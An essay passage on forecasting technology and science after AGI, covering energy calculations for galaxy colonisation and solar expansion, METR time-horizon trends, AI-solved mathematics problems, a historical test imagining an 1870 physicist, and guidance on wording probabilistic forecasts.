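The collectors then power the launch. Armstrong and Sandberg settle on a self-copying machine weighing 30 grams. With a fusion rocket to slow it down at the other end, the whole probe weighs 15 tonnes. Sending two probes at 80% of the speed of light to each of 762 million galaxies takes about 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. If the collectors turn a third of the sun's output into usable power and the launchers waste half of that, the time needed is

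1.37 × 10³⁰ / (3.8 × 10²⁶ × ⅓ × ½) ≈ 21,600 seconds

which is six hours. With a self-copying machine of 500 tonnes, the weight in a design from 1980, it would be 11,400 years. That is still very short beside the age of a galaxy, so their conclusion survives an error of many million times in the weight.

Binder's work on energy after AGI stays closer to home. He asks how fast an economy with plenty of robot labour could expand its power supply. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it pays back its energy in ten days. An economy that spent all this energy on more panels could double their number no faster than every

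ln 2 × 10 ≈ 7 days

Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to last for decades. Binder designs one to last a single year, a thin plastic film that robots would unroll across the ground and staple down. Including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power line, the system would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days if materials took as much energy to produce as they do now, or three days if they took the thermodynamic minimum. With the factories and the delays between steps included, his designs could double in ten days to a month.

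He leaves out a good deal, including the longer supply chains of robots and computer chips, which he thinks might hold growth back more than energy does. According to Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, which introduces an interview with him, he estimates that the whole economy would double in roughly a year with present production methods and free labour. The plastic film would also use up the known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, between five and six times the world's present power use. Going further would require finding more or changing the design.

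Neither calculation needs a theory of how superior minds think. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, explains that if a billion AI systems as good as human experts could build something within a few years, a billion cleverer ones could too, whatever concepts they used. If the expert-level systems would fail, though, a forecaster learns very little about the cleverer ones. Epoch AI also cites two successful forecasts. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there, and Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it picked these examples because they worked, and nobody has counted the failures.

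All this work describes what could happen. Armstrong and Sandberg assume for most of their paper that humanity strongly wants to colonise the universe. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), the interview with Binder, thought Binder's analyses showed that explosive industrial growth was possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it was. That seems right. A superior mind might see no point in visiting 762 million galaxies. It might also know a better source of energy, and then nobody would use the plastic film, even if Binder is right that it could work.

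### A century in ten years

A forecast of how fast science will move can leave open where it will go. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought say they think AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

These forecasts start from the difference between two growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the amount of work AI systems can do grows about 25-fold a year. This is because running a model of the same quality becomes roughly ten times cheaper each year, and companies have 2.5 times as much computing power for running models. AI starts from a low base, but if its contribution ever equals that of all human researchers, total research effort will begin to grow at something like AI's rate.

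Doubling research effort doesn't double progress, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and people working at the same time get in one another's way. Given both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold. In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment, but the projected growth is still a thousand times larger.

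The weak point is the allowance for experiments, because more thinking can't always shorten the wait for results. If a treatment needs three ten-year trials, each designed from the results of the one before, extra thinking will help only if it removes the need for a trial. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the overall pace is an average, so the decade could contain a century's progress even if medicine stood still while mathematics, computer science and simulation advanced rapidly. That is a fair defence of the average, but it makes the forecast less useful to a patient with swollen joints, who could still have them at the end of the decade.

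The forecast also measures future progress by comparing it with past progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse list developments from 1925 to 2025, including the theory of computation, the structure of DNA, game theory and second-wave feminism. Someone in 1925 could have predicted "about as much change as in the last hundred years" but could not have named most of these developments.

Measurements show that present AI systems are improving remarkably fast, at least in some kinds of work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this usually means the length of task, in time a human expert would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's tasks, most of them in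 software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case, but a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of up to that size, a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

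Even people who know the measurements well have trouble forecasting them. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. A model reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in March she called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR reported a horizon of 27 hours in November. That figure came from different tasks, but it suggests that her January guess was quite good.

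The trend may not carry over to ordinary research, where tasks are messier. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) found that, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing a test requires deciding what is worth finding out, which is close to the part of an outlook that is hardest to forecast.

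AI is already speeding up AI research. METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) by forecasting that in 2027 a company would probably do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human researchers. Outsiders can't easily check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

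### What a count of solved problems leaves out

The pace is easiest to see in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 through 2025 combined, and 16 times the rate in the best earlier year, when four were solved.

But every problem on that list had already been stated, and a count of solved problems leaves out questions that nobody has asked. Suppose an algebraist in 1820 had kept a similar list. It would have included finding a formula for the solutions of any fifth-degree equation, like the one schoolchildren learn for quadratics. Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that no such formula exists, so the algebraist would have crossed off one problem. A few years later, Évariste Galois worked out which equations do have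 formulas by studying the ways of swapping their solutions around. The algebraist's count would not have included the idea of a group, which Galois introduced in this work and which people have since used to classify crystals and subatomic particles.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026), a mathematician, ranks one of his theorems as his second-best result, although it is "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right. A theorem that depends on definitions its author has just made can't have been a famous open problem beforehand.

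The machines may still have new concepts, since an old question may need a new idea. The evidence from OpenAI's release of 6 October is mixed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 existing problems to its model and published results on 372. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two completely different problems. He was stunned, and called the solutions "deeply creative". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, sees clever new ideas in the papers and expects that mathematicians who understood them could do all sorts of new things with them. This suggests that counting how often people or machines later use an idea on problems it wasn't made to solve would be a better measure than counting answers, though the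 data will take some years to collect.

### A physicist in 1870

The physics of 1870 to 1970 is a good test because its concepts changed enormously and we know what happened. A very able physicist trying in 1870 to forecast the physics of 1970 would have known Newton's mechanics, the laws of thermodynamics and James Clerk Maxwell's new theory that light is an electromagnetic wave.

| Kind of forecast | What she could have got right | What she would have missed |
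|---|---|---|
| Limits | No engine will beat the limit set by thermodynamics | Nothing can overtake light |
| Engineering | Rockets could leave the earth | Nuclear reactors, transistors, lasers |
| Pace | About a hundred times as many papers | What the papers would be about |
| Answers | Physicists will explain the drift in Mercury's orbit | The earth has no speed through the ether |
| New concepts | Something is wrong with the theory of molecules | Quanta, curved spacetime |
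| Questions | Very little | Which particles make up a proton |

Her best limit, on the share of heat that an engine can turn into work, would have held. That share is at most 1 − T₂/T₁, where the engine takes in heat at temperature T₁ and gives it off at T₂, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 550°C and cooling water at 25°C, the limit is 1 − 298/823, or 64%. The best steam power stations of 1970 reached about 40%. But she might well have accepted Kelvin's figure for the age of the sun, which was far too low, and she knew of no law against travelling faster than light.

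She could also have shown that space travel was possible. From Newton's laws, a rocket that starts with mass m₀ and ends with mass m₁ gains a speed of

v = u × ln(m₀/m₁)

where u is the speed of its exhaust. Escaping the earth takes 11.2 kilometres a second, and burning hydrogen in oxygen can give an exhaust speed of about 4.4. The rocket must therefore start with e^(11.2/4.4), or about 13, times its final mass, ignoring air resistance and the fuel it spends holding itself up against gravity. She had every concept in this calculation, yet Tsiolkovsky didn't publish his version until 1903. Forecasters miss many things that they have the means to foresee.

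She could have predicted the pace of science by extending a trend. The historian Derek de Solla Price later found that the scientific literature had long been doubling roughly every 15 years. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(100/15), or about a hundred, in a century.

Her forecasts of answers would have been less successful. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, and Urbain Le Verrier suspected that an unseen planet was the cause. If she had bet that physicists would explain the discrepancy by 1970, she would have won, though the explanation was Einstein's curved spacetime rather than a planet. Nobody could have settled a bet that they would measure the earth's speed through the ether, because by then physicists had stopped believing in the ether.

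She had a clue to one of the new concepts. Maxwell's theory of gases predicted that the heat needed to warm a gas at constant pressure would be 1 + 2/f times the heat needed at constant volume, where f is the number of independent ways a molecule can move. A molecule that can travel in three directions and spin about three axes has f = 6, which gives a ratio of 1.33. Experiments on air gave about 1.41. Maxwell recognised in 1860 that this was a serious problem, but it was not fully explained until quantum mechanics. She could have identified where the theory would fail, but Popper's argument implies that she could not have predicted what would replace it.

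Someone in 1870 could hardly have guessed what physicists would want to know in 1970. Kelvin had proposed in 1867 that atoms were knotted rings of whirling ether, and his friend Peter Guthrie Tait later spent years cataloguing knots. In 1870, "Which knot is sodium?" was a respectable question for the coming century. By 1970, knots were a subject for mathematicians, and thousands of physicists were smashing together particles that no one in 1870 had heard of.

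This test makes her look more accurate than she was, because anyone who chooses her forecasts today knows which ones came true. It also involves no growth in intelligence. The physicists of 1970 had the same sort of brain as she did, and could have taught her everything in the table in a few years. Someone forecasting science after AGI should expect to do worse.

### Wording the forecast

Suppose the immunologist uses her page to forecast her own subject 20 years after AGI. She can state a limit with almost no hedging, as long as she names the theory or fact it depends on. "Nobody will have directly observed what a new drug does over 30 years" deserves odds of a thousand to one or better, because it depends only on the fact that 30 years will not have passed. "Nobody will be able to predict what a new drug does over 30 years" deserves far less confidence, because it assumes that no one will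 find a shortcut.

For engineering, a forecaster should write that a machine "could" be built and list her assumptions, such as the number of robots and the energy available. If her calculations are sound, she can be confident that the machine is possible. She should give a separate, lower probability that anyone will build it, because that also depends on what people or machines want by then and whether they have thought of something better.

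A claim about the pace of science needs a range, a unit and a field. A forecaster's colleagues could check "between 5 and 50 new treatments for arthritis", but not "a century of progress in medicine". The range should be wide, because even METR's measurements of existing models may be off by a factor of two, and wider still where the work involves waiting for patients.

Predictions about answers should begin with "if". She might give a 70% chance that doctors will still regard rheumatoid arthritis as one disease, and a 90% chance that, if they do, they will know what starts it. The chance that they will both keep the question and answer it is then

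0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63

The other 37% includes a 30% chance that the question will have lapsed, as the one about the ether did. That wouldn't necessarily be a failure, since the question may have lapsed because somebody understood the subject better.

A forecaster can predict that new concepts will emerge and where they are most likely to be needed, such as in explaining why a drug works for one patient but fails for another who seems just like him. She could reasonably give an 80% chance that somebody will explain this with an idea that immunology now lacks. She should give a very low probability to any particular description of that idea, and if she can describe it fully, it is a hypothesis she could start testing now.

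What she cares about now is her best evidence of which questions her expanded self will choose. She might be very confident that it will still be working on joints after a month, and much less confident that it will be after ten years. If she lists the ten questions that seem most likely to occupy it by then, she should assign a large share of the probability, perhaps more than half, to a question that isn't on the list.
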